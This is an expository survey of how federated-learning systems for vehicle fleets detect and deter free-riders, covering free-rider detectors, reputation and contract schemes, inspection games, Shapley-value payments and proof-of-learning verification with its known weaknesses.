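Using only the current round's table worked better in many cases, but it often missed free-riders that submit the difference between the last two shared models as their own work. Nakamura also devised a stronger version of this attack. The free-rider divides the difference between the models into many small steps, adds a little noise at each step and fills in its table as it goes, so the table looks more like the record of real training.

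### Simulating the cheat on the server

Both attacks start from earlier shared models, and the server has those models too. Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF, uses them to build the table that such a free-rider would submit. It then gives each participant $i$ a similarity score:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i - F_g \rVert_2 + \varepsilon}$$

$F_i$ is the participant's table, $F_g$ is the simulated one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the two tables have the same pattern and nearly the same values. A second score measures how far each table lies from everyone else's, which catches free-riders that submit random numbers. The server sorts participants into two groups using both scores. It flags the more unusual group only if at least half of its members exceed the threshold on one of the scores, and leaves the flagged group's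 updates out of that round's average.

Nakamura tested the detector in simulation with ten participants, one of which stopped training from the third round. The tests covered five attacks and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and Adult, a table of personal records used to predict income. Nakamura divided each dataset either evenly or unevenly among the participants.

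S2-WEF reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most free-riders and raises few false alarms. The table compares some of S2-WEF's results on unevenly divided data with those of the older method applied to one round at a time.

| Dataset | How the free-rider makes its update | Older method | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
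| MNIST | Resubmits the fleet's last progress | 0.184 | 0.992 |
| MNIST | Resubmits it in small noisy steps | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | Resubmits the fleet's last progress | 0.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Resubmits it in small noisy steps | 0.000 | 0.984 |
| Adult | Resubmits it in small noisy steps | 0.000 | 0.919 |
| Adult | Adds noise to the shared model | 0.980 | 0.861 |

The detector also worked when a different participant cheated in each round, when up to 40% of participants were free-riders, and when there were as many as 50 participants.

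### When the detector fails

The lowest score, 0.861, came mainly from one of five repeated runs, in which an honest participant's table happened to resemble the simulated forgery. Nakamura attributes this to the uneven data, and data from a vehicle fleet are also naturally uneven.

Even when every participant was honest, the detector flagged 8.8% of them on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or nearly one vehicle per round in a fleet of ten. This had little effect on the shared model, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.3% to 90.1%, but it would be unfair to honest vehicles if they lost their pay each time they were flagged.

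The detector also requires that free-riders make up fewer than half of the participants, because its thresholds depend on the median participant. The tenth vehicle could break this condition by registering under nine names. Large fleets are also a difficulty because the server compares every pair of tables, which means 45 comparisons for ten vehicles but 499,500 for 1,000. Nakamura designed the method for small groups of organisations and, for larger groups, suggests comparing each participant with only a sample of the others.

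A participant that has trained honestly for some time could also learn what its own tables normally look like and forge convincing ones later. Nakamura suggests choosing the layer at random, so a cheat would have to prepare forgeries for many layers. For a large model, this could take enough work to make honest training the better choice.

None of this catches the tenth vehicle if it trains on its 100 images for as many steps as everyone else, because its table then records real training.

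The server leaves a flagged update out of the average but does not otherwise penalise the participant, who still downloads the same shared model as everyone else. A free-rider that wanted only the model therefore loses nothing when caught. Nakamura leaves the design of suitable incentives to future work.

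## Reputation, contracts and payment by measured contribution

A participant that fails the checks described so far usually loses at most one round's pay, so researchers have also tried to make honest training more rewarding than cheating. For federated learning among vehicles, they have proposed excluding vehicles with a bad record, designing contracts that benefit honest vehicles most, fining lazy ones, and paying each vehicle according to how much its update contributed to the model.

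*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* splits an incentive system into four layers, which evaluate contributions, turn the evaluations into rewards, pay out the rewards, and track reputations. An error in the evaluation therefore carries over into the other three layers.

### How a reputation score works

Kang, Xiong and colleagues combined reputation with contracts in 2019 and described each in a separate article. The reputation article, *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, describes a scheme in which task publishers choose vehicles by their past behaviour. A vehicle applies for a task, and the publisher accepts it only if its reputation is above a threshold. During the task, the publisher marks each of the vehicle's rounds as good or bad. Roadside units and base stations store these records on a blockchain, where other publishers can read them.

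The publisher splits its opinion of a vehicle into belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to one:

$$b = (1-u)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad T = b + \gamma u$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of good rounds, $\beta$ is the number of bad rounds, $u$ is the share of data packets lost on the wireless link, and $T$ is the reputation. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much of the uncertainty from packet loss counts in the vehicle's favour. With 18 good rounds, two bad rounds, 10% packet loss and $\gamma = 0.5$, belief is 0.81 and the reputation is 0.86.

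Kang and colleagues weight the counts so that recent rounds matter more than old ones and good rounds more than bad ones. They also give more weight to the opinions of publishers that have dealt with the vehicle often. The publisher then averages the other publishers' opinions and combines the result with its own, so that a group of colluding publishers cannot create a good reputation by themselves.

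In one simulation, a vehicle behaved well for six tasks to build its score and then trained on bad data 80% of the time. Its reputation fell faster at first than under two simpler scoring methods, although one of those overtook it after 12 iterations. In another simulation, the shared model became more accurate as the publisher raised its threshold. The bad participants in these tests had mislabelled images or too few kinds of image, and none was a free-rider.

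A reputation is only as accurate as the ratings it is based on. Kang and colleagues use BlockFL's computing-time check to detect lazy vehicles, and to detect saboteurs they use defences such as rejecting updates that lower the model's accuracy. They expect this accuracy test to work only if vehicles hold similar data.

The tenth vehicle passes both checks by training on its 100 images ninety times. After 20 good rounds out of 20, with 10% packet loss, its reputation is 0.95. An honest vehicle on mountain roads might lose 40% of its packets, the top of the range in the simulations, and have five of its 20 updates rejected because its images are unusual, which would give it a reputation of 0.65.

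Vehicles can also escape a bad reputation if they can register again under a new name. New vehicles in the simulations started at 0.5, and all three scoring methods performed equally well with any threshold above 0.45. A publisher that set its threshold between 0.45 and 0.5 would accept every newcomer, including a vehicle it had just excluded under another name. Publishers check identities, so the risk depends largely on how hard it is to get a new one.

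### A menu of contracts

A publisher can learn about a vehicle's past behaviour from its reputation, but not about the quality of the data it holds today, which the vehicle knows. Contract theory, a branch of economics, addresses this kind of imbalance with a menu of contracts designed so that each party's choice reveals what it knows.

The menu that Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) describe in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* pairs processor speeds with rewards. Faster training is worth more to the publisher, which wants the round to finish soon, but it uses more electricity. One pass over the data costs a vehicle

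$$E(f) = \zeta\, c\, s\, f^2$$

where $s$ is the number of samples, $c$ is the number of processor cycles per sample, $f$ is the speed and $\zeta$ is a property of the chip. Vehicles with better data need fewer passes. Kang and colleagues capture this with a type $\theta_n$, which is higher for better data, and a constant $\psi$, so that a vehicle of type $n$ needs $\psi/\theta_n$ passes.

The contract for type $n$ asks for speed $f_n$ and pays $R_n$. The menu must satisfy two inequalities. Individual rationality means that each type at least breaks even on its own contract, after paying $E^{\text{com}}$ to transmit its update:

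$$R_n - \frac{\psi}{\theta_n}E(f_n) - E^{\text{com}} \ge 0$$

Incentive compatibility means that no type does better with a contract meant for another type $m$:

$$R_n - \frac{\psi}{\theta_n}E(f_n) \;\ge\; R_m - \frac{\psi}{\theta_n}E(f_m) \qquad \text{for all } m \neq n$$

Suppose a vehicle with good data needs one pass and a vehicle with poor data needs two. A pass at speed 1 uses one unit of energy, a pass at speed 2 uses four, and transmission uses none. The publisher offers a payment of 2 for slow training and 6 for fast training.

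| Vehicle | Profit from the slow contract | Profit from the fast contract |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data, two passes | 2 − 2 = 0 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Good data, one pass | 2 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

Both inequalities hold, so the vehicle with poor data picks the slow contract and the vehicle with good data picks the fast one. Their choices reveal their types without anyone inspecting their images. The publisher only needs to know how common each type is.

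Kang and colleagues simulated 100 data owners of ten types on MNIST. Each of the four types whose profits they plotted made the most profit with the contract meant for it. The publisher also earned more than in a model where it sets a price and the data owners decide how much work to do.

### What the publisher has to observe

Every figure in that table assumes that the vehicle does what its contract requires. If nobody can check, the vehicle with poor data can sign the fast contract, train slowly and make 4 instead of 0. It can also skip training and make 6, as can the vehicle with good data. Every vehicle then signs the fast contract, so the choice no longer reveals which vehicles have good data. A menu of contracts reveals a participant's type only if the publisher can observe what the participant delivers.

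In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the publisher blacklists a vehicle that misbehaves and withholds its payment, but it sees only the vehicle's update and when it arrives. Training time is $cs/f$, so a vehicle that uses half its images ($s$) at half the agreed speed ($f$) finishes at the same time as an honest one and, by the energy formula, uses one-eighth of the electricity.

A later design, *Blockchain Based Secure and Truthful Entity Participation Scheme*, adds a committee of witnesses, chosen by reputation, to audit participants and settle payments. In its simulations, participants did best by disclosing their type truthfully and making an effort. However, the blockchain holds only essential metadata, which cannot by itself show that a car trained on its images, so the witnesses would need other evidence.

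### Inspecting vehicles that may be lazy

Inspections cost money, so a publisher would rather inspect only some participants. *An Incentive Mechanism of Incorporating Supervision Game for Federated Learning* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to autonomous driving, where the participants are vehicles. It uses a supervision game in which participants may be lazy and the publisher may check on them, and it evaluates participants by their reputation and the quality of their models.

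The simplest version of such a game has one round. A vehicle earns $R$, and honest training costs it $c$. The publisher inspects with probability $q$, and a lazy vehicle that it catches loses its pay and owes a fine $F$. An honest vehicle makes $R - c$. A lazy one makes $(1-q)R - qF$ on average. Honesty pays better when

$$q\,(R+F) > c$$

or, in words, when the probability of inspection times the loss if caught is greater than the cost saved. If pay is 10 cents, training costs 2 cents and the fine is 10 cents, the publisher must inspect more than 10% of the time. Without the fine it would have to inspect more than 20% of the time.

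When every vehicle trains honestly, the publisher can save money by no longer inspecting, but some vehicles will soon start skipping training again. Suppose an inspection costs 1 cent and the publisher keeps whatever a lazy vehicle loses. If neither side can commit in advance, then in equilibrium the publisher inspects 10% of the time and vehicles skip training 5% of the time, which leaves both sides indifferent between their options. If the publisher can commit to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time, for instance through a smart contract that picks vehicles at random, vehicles no longer gain by skipping training.

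Real inspections also make mistakes. If an inspection catches a lazy vehicle with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses an honest one with probability $a$, the condition becomes

$$q\,(d-a)(R+F) > c$$

If an inspection has a 90% chance of catching a lazy vehicle and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an honest one, the publisher in the example must inspect more than 12.5% of the time. If it is equally likely to flag lazy and honest vehicles ($d = a$), no amount of inspecting helps. A test of model quality comes close to this case when the tenth vehicle trains on ninety copies of each image.

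Even with perfect inspections, the tenth vehicle is harder to deter than a lazy one, because inflating its pay is worth far more than saving electricity. At a hundredth of a cent per image, it would earn 1 cent honestly and 90 cents by lying. Without a fine, the publisher would have to inspect it in 99% of rounds to deter it. Inspecting it in only 10% of rounds would require a fine of about 8 dollars, or 800 times its honest pay, and the vehicle would have to deposit that money beforehand, since it could otherwise leave without paying the fine.

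Large fines make false accusations expensive for honest vehicles. An honest vehicle with 1,000 images earns 10 cents a round. If the publisher inspects it 10% of the time and wrongly accuses it in 10% of those inspections, it loses an average of 8.1 cents a round.

Reputation can replace part of the fine through the threat of losing future work. A publisher can also audit several stages of one training run, which changes the calculation, as the section on random audits explains.

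The choice of what to inspect matters as much as how often to inspect. Fu and colleagues judge the model, whereas Zhan (2025) describes a supervision game for traffic data in which the inspector checks the data themselves. It measures mutual information, a statistic for how much one set of data reveals about another. The buyer picks the most suitable data provider for each road segment and penalises lazy providers. In simulations on real traffic data, predictions of traffic flow improved by 11.23% and of density by 23.15%, and the buyer was 130 to 400 dollars better off than with the benchmark method.

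### The Shapley value

A publisher can avoid judging effort altogether by paying for results. The difficulty is that participants' results overlap, since two cars that photograph the same streets teach the model much the same things. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Joint Resource Allocation in Blockchain-based Federated Learning*, define it for federated learning as

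$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants, $S$ is a group without participant $i$, and $v(S)$ measures the quality of the model that group produces. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if all participants join one by one in random order.

Suppose A alone would improve the model by 6 points, B alone by 4, and both together by 8. If A joins first, A adds 6 and B adds 2. If B joins first, each adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives A 5 points and B 3, which add up to the 8 they produced together.

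Now D submits a copy of A's update. Whichever of A and D joins second adds nothing. Averaged over the six possible joining orders, A, B and D each earn 2.67. D did no training but takes a third of the money, mostly from A, whose pay falls from 5 to 2.67. The Shapley value measures usefulness, and a copied update is as useful as the original, so the payment rule needs a separate guarantee that each update is newly computed.

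The Shapley value works much better against a participant that registers several times. If A had submitted the copy under a second name, its total would have risen only from 5 to 5.33. With nine names A would earn 5.8, and it could never earn more than 6, because B always adds at least 2. Giving every name equal weight would not limit A's gain in this way.

Wang and colleagues use the value only to cap what each client can earn for training. Below the cap, they pay for each second of training. A client that slows its processor therefore earns more and uses less energy, until it reaches the cap or the deadline.

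### FedCoin

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires testing a model for every possible group of participants. With $n$ participants, there are $2^n$ groups, because each participant is either in a group or out. That makes 1,024 groups for ten participants, over a million for twenty, and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

*FedCoin* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaces proof of work with the heavy computation of Shapley values. Under its consensus rule, proof of Shapley, miners compete by estimating these values instead of solving puzzles.

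1. Whoever wants the model pays the server. In one example, Liu and colleagues divide the money so that 70% goes to the participants who train, 10% to the server and 20% to the miners.
2. After a round of training, the server gives the miners every participant's update.
3. Each miner puts the participants in a random order, adds their updates one at a time, and records how much each changes the model's loss, a measure of its error. It repeats this with new orders, averages the results and broadcasts its estimate.
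4. A miner wins the block when its own estimate is close enough to the average of all the estimates. The other miners check this before accepting the block.
5. The winner receives the money and pays each participant in proportion to its Shapley value. Participants with a negative value receive nothing but pay no fine.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on MNIST with 100 participants in ten groups. Members of the first group held all ten digits, those of the second held nine, and so on down to a single digit. Shapley values fell from each group to the next, and only the first five groups had positive ones. The other half of the participants would have earned nothing, although they had trained honestly on real data. Vehicles that drive on only a few kinds of road would probably be in the same position.

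Random sampling made the calculation possible, but it still took a lot of computation. The number of random orders that the winning miner needed levelled off at about 2,500. With 100 participants, each order requires 100 tests, so 2,500 orders require about 250,000 tests per block. If one test took a second, the winner would need almost three days of computation for each round of training, and the other miners would repeat most of it.

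FedCoin's miners could also skip testing the models. To win, a miner needs an estimate close to the average, which everyone can see, so a miner that broadcasts the average it has received as its own result would pass the published check. Miners also need every individual update, which conflicts with the masking protocol that Liu and colleagues themselves propose for combining updates.

*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) treats FedCoin as the model example of a consensus rule based on contributions. It describes a later design, proof of collaborative learning, as building on the same foundation. This design tests submitted models and shares the reward among several winners.

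### Paying by similarity, with and without secret scores

Because Shapley values take so much computation, many systems use a score that takes less, based on how closely the direction of a participant's update matches that of the average update. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares how much of the reward cheats can capture under such a score in two smart contracts. Both pay in tokens that participants can use but not resell. The standard contract publishes every participant's score, from 0 to 100, and pays in proportion to it. The private contract keeps scores secret. Participants use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their score is at least 50, and everyone who passes receives the same amount.

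The experiment had 30 participants training on MNIST for 20 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. Five were adversaries: two submitted zeros, two submitted random noise, and one resubmitted old updates. Sendros and colleagues repeated the experiment three times.

| Result | Public scores | Secret scores with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' share of the reward | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Range over the three runs | 9.30% to 10.90% | 15.09% to 31.58% |
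| Rounds in which only adversaries were paid, on average | 0 | 3 of 20 |

The adversaries, who made up 16.67% of the participants, earned less than a proportional share when scores were public and considerably more when scores were secret.

A threshold scheme pays a barely acceptable update as much as an excellent one. Sendros and colleagues prove that, if everyone passes and commits equal resources, cheats earn more under a threshold than under pay proportional to score whenever their updates score lower than those of honest participants. For example, if 20 honest participants score 75 and ten false identities score 50, the false identities receive 33% of the reward under the threshold and 25% under proportional pay.

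The larger problem is in the score itself. The average update contains a tenth of each participant's own update, so each participant is partly compared with itself. For random noise, which resembles nobody else's update, the similarity is approximately

$$\cos(\delta_i, \bar\delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert}{K\,\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the noise, $\bar\delta$ is the average update and $K$ is the number of participants in the round. The noise had a length of about 2.1 throughout. As the model neared its final state, honest updates shrank and the average shrank with them. Once the average was down to 0.42, the formula gives $2.1/(10 \times 0.42) = 0.5$, which is a passing score of 50.

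In one run, the average score of honest participants fell from 72.1 in the first five rounds to 28.0 in the last five, while the average score of the noise rose from 6.1 to 48.8. In round 14 nobody passed, so the contract could not pay anyone, and from round 17 onwards the adversaries received every token. A public threshold of 50 would have let the same noise through, so the secrecy did not cause this. Sendros and colleagues suggest comparing each update with the average of the others, or considering a participant's earlier scores.

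The zero-knowledge proof shows only that a number is at least 50. The current version does not tie that number to the score the server calculated, so a participant could prove the claim for a made-up score. Sendros and colleagues propose having the server sign each score. They also assume that the server is honest, and it receives every update in readable form.

### A score that needs no test images

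One recent experiment includes almost exactly the tenth vehicle's strategy of padding its dataset. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) scores updates without test images and without relying on reported sample counts. The model's last layer has one row of weights for each class the model can recognise, and the method measures how evenly an update's changes to that layer are spread over the classes.

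If $M$ is the update to that layer, the server calculates $MM^\top$, scales it so that its eigenvalues $p_j$ add up to one, and takes their entropy:

$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

An update scores 2.30 if it affects ten classes equally, 0.69 if it affects two equally, and 0 if it affects only one. Ukaye and colleagues found that the score is less informative when participants have the same mix of classes but different amounts of data. They therefore built a second version, which also measures how well each update agrees with the combined update, class by class. It gives more weight to whichever measure ranks participants more consistently from round to round.

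For CIFAR-10 images with unequal amounts of data, the correlation between participants' scores and the accuracy each could reach by training alone was 0.81 using entropy alone and 0.95 using the combined version, where 1 would be perfect. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.40.

In the free-rider test, one of five participants had very little data and duplicated it until its dataset was as large as the average. The server flagged participants whose scores were far from the median. Both versions detected the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and later parts of training. Early on, they missed it more often and sometimes flagged an honest participant instead.

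This is the best evidence so far that a check can catch the tenth vehicle when it pads its 100 images to 1,000 and trains on all of them. The test was small, with five participants and one cheat that made no effort to hide. An honest vehicle whose images show only one or two kinds of object would also have low entropy and might look like a free-rider.

Entropy alone would also reward random noise, because a random update to a last layer with many more columns than rows changes all the classes about equally, which puts its entropy close to the maximum. Ukaye and colleagues leave malicious free-riders to other defences. The second measure in their combined version might help, since noise rarely agrees with the combined update. But, as in the experiment of Sendros and colleagues, that measure compares an update with a total that includes it, and with only five participants each update makes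 up a larger part of the total. Neither measure gives a vehicle a higher payment for having real data, which is the aim of the truthful payments described in the section on evidence about training data.

### What the blockchain settles

Once someone has decided what each participant should earn, a blockchain can ensure payment. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this step, which it calls reward settlement. After each round, the server calculates a list of rewards and puts a commitment to it on a public blockchain. In the cheaper version of the protocol, participants have a period in which to challenge a false commitment. In the faster version, the server attaches a short cryptographic proof that the commitment is valid, so nobody needs to wait. Honest participants need to send transactions only if they have to challenge something.

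The protocol guards against a server that announces one list and commits to another, refuses to commit, or withholds payment. A participant can lose at most one round's reward before it notices and leaves. The protocol worked with up to 800 participants, and settling 50 rounds cost about 4 dollars. By comparison, Sendros and colleagues calculate that Ethereum's current limit on transaction size allows their contracts to pay only about 270 participants at a time.

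Liang and colleagues take the list of rewards as given and explicitly leave the evaluation of contributions to other systems. They also leave out collusion between the server and participants. If the tenth vehicle is credited with 9,000 images on the list, it can challenge a server that tries to pay it for fewer.

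## Proof-of-learning: logging the training run and replaying parts of it

Computing times, test scores and reputations are indirect evidence that a vehicle trained. A vehicle can provide more direct evidence by keeping a record of the training run, so that someone else can repeat parts of it and compare the results. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning on this principle for two uses. A genuine training record can settle a dispute between two parties who both claim a finished model, and a company that spreads its training over outside workers can use such records to check the work they return. A fleet of vehicles resembles the second case, except that the company hands out the data and so knows what its workers trained on.

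### What goes into the log

The prover, meaning the party whose training is in question, records four things during the run.

1. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, saved every $k$ steps.
2. Batch indices, which list the samples used in each step.
3. Signatures of those samples. These are fingerprints that stop the prover from producing different data later.
4. Settings such as the learning rate, the loss function and the model's architecture.

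The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. Encryption stops others from copying the log, and the timestamp shows who published first.

Checkpoints take up most of the space in the log. If training runs for $E$ epochs (passes over the data) of $S$ steps each, the log holds $ES/k$ checkpoints, each as large as the model. The ResNet-20 that Jia and colleagues tested has about 270,000 weights and trained for 78,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, saving every step would take about 84 gigabytes, while saving once per epoch would take about 216 megabytes. Storing the weights at half precision halves both figures.

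### Replaying the largest updates

The verifier first checks where training began. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the first checkpoint looks like a draw from the declared distribution. On average, ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

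The verifier then works through the log one epoch at a time.

1. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and ranks these updates by size.
2. It picks the $Q$ largest updates in the epoch.
3. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, obtains the samples for the next $k$ steps, checks them against their signatures, and runs the steps itself to reach $W'_{t+k}$.
4. It compares its result with the logged checkpoint and accepts the update if

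$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. One failure is enough to reject the whole log.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest steps tend to be small. A log pieced together from unrelated training runs has a jump where the pieces meet, and in their tests that jump was much larger than any honest step. Checking the largest update in each epoch would have found it, while replaying the same number of random steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

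The verifier replays $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps, a fraction $Qk/S$ of the original training, so saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but increases the computation needed for verification. With one checkpoint per epoch, $k$ equals $S$, and checking one update per epoch means repeating the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch and $Q = 1$, the verifier repeats a tenth of the run, but the ResNet-20 log grows to about 2.2 gigabytes.

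### Why a replay does not match exactly

Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that different processors add them in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so these small differences accumulate.

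Jia and colleagues measured how far a replayed training run ends up from the original. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, each for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, then replayed the training from the same initial weights with the same batches in the same order. They calculated the error as the distance between the original and the replay divided by the typical distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means that the replay is as far from the original as an unrelated model would typically be. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, using the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between sets of weights.

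| What the verifier replays | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic settings | 0.569 |

Repeating the whole run therefore gives almost no evidence that the prover carried it out. The deterministic settings removed some of the noise, but they slowed training considerably, reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help with ResNet-50.

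Short replays work because the verifier restarts each one from a logged checkpoint, which keeps the error from building up. Jia and colleagues show that if every step adds independent noise, the uncertainty about the outcome grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible training paths grows exponentially. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error on CIFAR-10 was still well below 1.

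Some designs have tried to do without a tolerance. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that compares fingerprints of the weights. These match only if every digit does, so an honest log can fail the check. Another option is to fix every source of randomness in advance, which the section on random audits discusses.

### Why the check accepts false logs

The security of the original scheme depends on a conjecture by Jia and colleagues that someone holding a finished model could not reconstruct a training history for it with less computation than training takes. They tried running training backwards from the final weights, which took at least as much computation as training forwards, but they could not prove that no more efficient method exists.

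The same seven researchers, joined by Congyu Fang, later re-examined the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They separate two requirements for a log. It must show that the recorded steps are real training steps, and that its holder was the first to train the model.

The log did not show that the training steps were real. In the same ResNet experiments, false logs passed the check even when the verifier replayed every update, and producing them took far less computation than training. The check is weak because it uses one fixed tolerance for the whole run, although honest steps vary in size and noise. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest step is too wide for some of them.

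Checking only the largest updates also failed. The prover can partly control how large its updates are, and so which ones the verifier replays. It can then do just enough real training to pass the check and very little for the rest of the log.

Fang and colleagues also proved that any required rate of accepting honest steps has a smallest tolerance that achieves it, and any limit on accepting false steps has a largest tolerance that stays within it. If that largest tolerance is below the smallest one, no tolerance can meet both targets. Nobody knows how to calculate either value, because the noise depends on the processor, the software and the state of the model. Nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps whose validity would guarantee that the rest are valid, either.

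The log did better at showing who trained first. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of steering a new training run towards a known set of final weights, including reordering the data and inventing new data, and none reached the target with less computation than training. Proving that this is impossible would require a better understanding of how training moves between the many possible solutions for a neural network, which is an open problem in learning theory. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof of learning among the unsolved problems of verification.

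A vehicle fleet needs to know whether each vehicle really performed its training steps, and false logs defeated that check in practice. This failure matters more to a fleet than proof-of-learning's success, because nobody in a fleet disputes who trained the shared model first. A free-rider also has an easier task than someone trying to claim a stolen model, because it does not have to reach any particular set of weights.

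### Measuring the error against the size of the step

Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks and grows with the update. If $g$ is the movement of the weights recorded in the log and $g'$ is the movement in the verifier's replay, the verifier accepts the update only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The rule limits the difference in direction as well as in length. With $\alpha = 1$, the two movements must point within 60 degrees of each other, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, within about 6 degrees. Noise that turned an update around would make the model worse, so an honest replay should point in roughly the same direction as the log.

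With $\alpha = 1$, the rule rejected the false logs that had passed the fixed tolerance. In all five runs, it still accepted honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. But 60 degrees is a wide margin, and the best value of $\alpha$ depends on the hardware and software. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether an adversary who knows the rule could get around it. The rule also does not help the verifier decide which updates to replay.

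Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, combine a relative tolerance with random selection. Their system is meant for scientists who check one another's experiments. The prover commits to its checkpoints, and a random draw made afterwards decides which stretches of training the verifier replays. The error is the distance between the replayed and the logged result, divided by the distance that the replay moved. If the prover skipped a share $s$ of the run, the chance that $m$ random draws all miss the skipped part is at most

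$$(1-s)^m$$

With ten draws, the formula gives a prover a 35% chance of passing if it skipped a tenth of the run and a 0.1% chance if it skipped half. In experiments with three small networks, between 31% and 49% of the runs with a tenth missing passed, and none of those with half missing did. Catching 95% of the runs with a tenth missing would take 29 draws. The formula holds only if the prover commits to the whole run before any draw. If the draws come out one epoch at a time, a prover that has seen the last one can stop training without being caught.

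Noise remained a problem. The verifier set the tolerance from its own honest runs, and for a small network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a replay can differ from the logged result by 84% of the distance it moved and still pass. One false run passed because the verifier sampled a stretch that the prover had partly computed, and the error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The check also wrongly rejected about 3% of this network's honest runs.

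Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the replay was necessary by using statistical detectors to look for false runs in the gradient statistics that provers reported. When the prover filled the gaps with statistics from its own genuine training, the detectors ranked a false run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Nakamura's free-rider detector also relies on tables that participants fill in themselves, so it could have the same weakness.

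Each replay took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also had to complete a full training run to set the tolerance. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training. A fleet might spread that overhead over many vehicles if they had similar processors.

Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the raw direction of change computed from a batch, before the training software rescales it and caps its size, and those steps can hide a deviation. They also compare the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. They set the limits on acceptable differences using honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor. For a fixed training set-up, these limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest runs.

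They then tested an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change the model's behaviour while staying within them. The attack never succeeded against their method, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, but it succeeded against the original proof-of-learning test even when the log recorded every step. Their method required 14.3% more computation.

Su and colleagues claim only to detect deviations that show up in the gradients, and they rely on a committee with an honest majority for the replay. They designed the method for companies that pay others to train on a dataset the committee can also read, and it doesn't keep the data private if a dispute arises. In a fleet, however, the data belong to the party under inspection.

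### Watermarks in place of replay

PoLO avoids showing the data to anyone. The prover trains a hidden pattern, or watermark, into the weights and replaces it at regular intervals. Each watermark is calculated from the weights at the end of the previous interval, the prover's identity and a secret number from the verifier, so the prover can't know the next watermark until it has finished the current interval.

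To check an interval, the verifier asks for the weights at its start and end, calculates the expected watermark, and compares it with the one it extracts. It also tests the model's accuracy on a public test set. For a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, checking all the intervals took 76 seconds, compared with 1,531 seconds for replay. Watermarking added about 20 seconds to a training run of almost 27 minutes, and accuracy hardly changed. Across all their experiments, Deng and colleagues report a verification overhead between 1.5% and 10% of that of earlier methods.

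They also report that forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as producing an honest one. However, both attacks they tested are forms of model theft, in which the attacker starts from an honest prover's checkpoints and tries to replace the watermarks. They did not test a participant who trains its own model with less effort or less data than it claims. PoLO relies mainly on the accuracy test to catch someone who inserts watermarks without learning anything. In federated learning, the shared model that every vehicle receives might already pass that test.

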